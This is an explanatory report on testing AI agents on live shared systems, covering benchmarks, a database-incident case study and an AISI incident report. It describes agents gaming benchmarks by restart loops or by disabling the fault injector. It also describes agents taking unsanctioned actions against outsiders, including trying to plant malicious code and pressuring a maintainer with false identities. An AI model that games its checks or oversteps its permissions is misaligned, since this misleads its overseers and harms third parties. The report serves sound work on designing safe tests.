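When the agent handles half the requests, its failure rate and the clerks' differ by only 2 points, but replacing the clerks entirely would raise the overall failure rate by 10 points. The overwrites harm both groups equally, so their effect cancels out in the comparison.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the clerks' and the agent's own failure rates, $k$ the rate of damage from overwrites if the agent handles every request, and $s$ the agent's share of the requests. The total failure rates are $a + ks$ for clerks and $b + ks$ for the agent. The agent's rate minus the clerks' rate is always $b - a$, however many requests the company includes, but switching completely from clerks to the agent changes the failure rate by $b - a + k$.

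### Randomising teams or time periods

The company can reduce this problem by randomising whole teams that look after separate accounts, so that some teams give all their refunds to the agent and the others give it none. If teams share no accounts, the failure rates are 15% and 5%, and the measured difference is the correct 10 points. If a quarter of the writes to each team's accounts come from other teams, half of which use the agent, the rates become 14% and 6%. The difference is then 8 points, which is still too small but much closer than 2.

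This makes the result less precise, because refunds within a team tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 teams handling 500 refunds each, even a correlation of 0.01 within teams means the 10,000 refunds give only about as much precision as 1,670 independent ones.

A shop where every team uses the same accounts can randomise time periods instead. In some weeks the agent handles all refunds, and in others clerks do. The main difficulty is that effects carry over from one period to the next. If the agent overwrites a credit on Sunday and somebody finds the error on Monday, after clerks have taken over, the error may count against the clerks. The tester can trace each error to the write that caused it, or leave out the first day or two of each period. Longer periods reduce the carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare.

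Both designs estimate the effect of a complete switch. A company that plans to keep using both clerks and agents should also have some teams divide their requests between the two, and compare the failure rates of whole teams.

### Operations benchmarks on running software

Few researchers can experiment on a company's customers, but several benchmarks run agents on working software under load. According to *RIVA* (2026), AIOpsLab deploys a set of small services, injects faults, generates user traffic and exports logs and measurements. ITBench has 94 scenarios, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) reports that early success rates on it were 13.8% for reliability tasks and 25.2% for security and compliance tasks.

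Agents have since become much better at such problems. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench among its 90. On these 34, Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, was run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It repaired the fault in 83.3% of runs, and both diagnosed and repaired it in 63.7%.

An agent can pass the older benchmarks without making a proper repair. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because the alert clears even though the defect remains. In both benchmarks an agent can also find the program that injects the fault and turn it off.

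The background load in these tests rarely changes anything that could make a repair wrong. Simulated shoppers place orders, but they can't edit the settings and software versions that the agent repairs. Their traffic mainly affects symptoms such as error counts. Lyu and colleagues had to add a second agent to AIOpsLab tasks to make writes collide. All 40 ITBench scenarios that *StarHarness* (2026) uses end with a diagnosis, so the agent doesn't need to write to the system.

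#### Disturbances that go away

Clark and colleagues also add noise. Every five minutes, their software starts two random disturbances that last two minutes each, such as a slow network or a restart of an unrelated program. They ran each agent three times on all 90 problems, with and without this noise. The table shows how often each agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault:

| Agent and model | Without noise | With noise |
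|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The disturbances clear up by themselves and don't cause the failure, so they resemble the benign changes in the account test. Agents often mistook the first plausible anomaly for the fault. Some then found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit their first diagnosis. These results are good evidence that unrelated changes can distract an agent, but they don't measure how agents handle a change that makes their own write wrong.

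Smaller groups of problems give less reliable results. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded in 48.7% of runs with noise and 28.2% without it. With 39 runs in each condition, this reversal could easily be due to chance.

Clark and colleagues object to snapshots like those of Wang and colleagues because an agent can't try something on a frozen system and watch how it responds, which is much of what the job requires.

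#### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps one system running throughout a session instead of resetting it after each fault. Its software introduces about 60 faults in an hour, some through plausible but defective code changes that pass the usual checks. About six faults are active at a time, and the software removes each one after 4 to 12 minutes. The agent starts a turn every two minutes, has up to 110 seconds to work, and can keep notes for its next turn.

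For each fault $f$, let $a_f$, $b_f$ and $c_f$ be 1 if the agent groups the alerts correctly, names the cause and repairs the fault, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ faults, and no attempts at forbidden actions, the score is

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_f \frac{a_f + a_f b_f + a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

The best of ten methods scored 41.3, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A fixed table of rules, with no language model, came second with 33.5. Some agents left users worse off. With one method running on Kimi K2.5, users experienced 50% more degraded service than with no agent.

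The repair rate is low partly because an agent gets only about two to six turns before a fault disappears. In lighter sessions with five faults that stayed until the end, one agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full sessions, but Tian and colleagues caution that the two kinds of session also differed in other ways. They tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which is a leading model. One agent's score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three fault schedules for the same shop.

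In SRE-Marathon, another writer changes the services the agent repairs, but only between the agent's turns, so its changes can't fall between a read and a write in the same turn. They can still make the agent's notes out of date. For two of the methods, 46% and 47% of the actions targeted a service with no active fault. Some of these may have been attempts to repair faults that had already gone, though a wrong diagnosis would look the same. The benchmark would need barrier injection to test collisions within a turn.

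### Ten days of database incidents

Pinto studied Claude Code working on a company's messaging engine. The engine sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, text message and email, with up to 22,000 waiting at once. Over ten days, Claude Code diagnosed eight database incidents under Pinto's direction, and the team made 22 commits to fix them.

Five of the incidents depended on several processes running at the same time, and the agent's first explanation was wrong in all five. In two of the other three incidents, the first fix was enough. In the third, it removed the symptom but not the cause. A wrong guess could waste a lot of time, because the agent often had to release a new version to test its idea, and each release took about twelve minutes.

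In one incident, a process read a batch of messages, but a clean-up process deleted some of them before the first process could update them. The update failed on a missing message, and the software abandoned the whole pass without sending anything. The agent first blamed an older fault and for a while looked at the test system instead of production. The fix was to update a message only if it was still waiting, much like a predicate guard.

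Pinto concludes that lack of access held the agent back more than poor reasoning. For example, the agent couldn't see which process held a lock, and the application's log cut off the deadlock reports before they identified every process involved. All five incidents involved an access gap, but four also involved a reasoning error, so the two counts differ by only one incident.

The study covers one agent, one system and one team. Pinto, who had directed the agent during the incidents, classified them alone, and nobody checked the classification. A DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17%, but Pinto didn't match mistakes to models. A coding agent had written the first version of the system, so it may have had more concurrency bugs than most systems.

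The races were also inside the software under repair, so the study can't provide a failure rate for collisions between the agent's writes and those of its colleagues. It does show why a live test needs a continuous record of locks and complete deadlock reports, since the locks are usually gone by the time someone investigates.

### Conflicting requests from several users

A test can involve several users without any simultaneous writes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Muses-Bench, in which one agent serves people with different levels of authority and different private information. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks the agent to continue. In other tasks, the agent guards a salary database or schedules a meeting.

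Muses-Bench tested 26 models and found that leading ones often failed to prioritise consistently when requests conflicted, and that privacy violations increased over longer conversations. Requests arrive in turns, and the agent sees all the requests in a turn before it acts. No record changes between when the agent reads it and when it writes to it, so the benchmark tests whether the agent obeys the right person, but not whether it overwrites someone's work. Language models play the users in the salary and meeting tasks.

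### When a test reaches outsiders

Tests on live systems can affect people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

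In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

The 10 runs in 122 aren't an estimate of how often ordinary agents behave like this, because the task was hard and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs weren't independent, since later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. On a live system, resetting the tester's own machines doesn't remove what an agent has left elsewhere.

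### Conditions for a responsible live test

The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test. A shop can ask customers whether an agent may handle their complaints, and it should also tell the clerks who share the accounts about the test, because the agent may overwrite their work. Clerks who know about the agent may check balances more carefully than usual, which would distort the measurement. The shop can limit this effect by telling them when the test runs but not which refunds the agent handles.

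People outside the test can't consent, so the agent's permissions have to keep it away from them. AISI now plans to require a reason before giving an agent internet access, and advises other testers not to rely on the model's restraint. A list of forbidden actions isn't enough, because no agent in SRE-Marathon attempted a forbidden action, yet up to 35% of one agent's actions affected services outside the incident it was working on. The shop could give the agent its own login that can add at most 20, and only to the accounts of customers who have consented.

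The company should try its undo procedure before the test, including on an account that a clerk has changed after the agent did. It can hold emails and other irreversible actions until a person approves them. Testers can't remove some traces on their own. AISI needed help from GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left there.

The tester also needs to set a stopping rule before the results come in. Suppose the shop can tolerate wrong balances in 1% of refunds and decides to stop the test if it finds three such errors in the first 100 refunds. The chance of stopping is 8% if the true error rate is 1%, which would be unnecessary, and 88% if the true rate is 5%. A single unauthorised action against an outsider should end the test immediately.

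A stopping rule limits the damage only if somebody finds the errors quickly. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. If the agent made 100 refunds a day and the shop took three days to find a wrong balance, the agent would make another 300 refunds before the shop noticed. The harness should therefore check each balance right after the agent changes it and pause the agent automatically when the number of errors reaches the limit.
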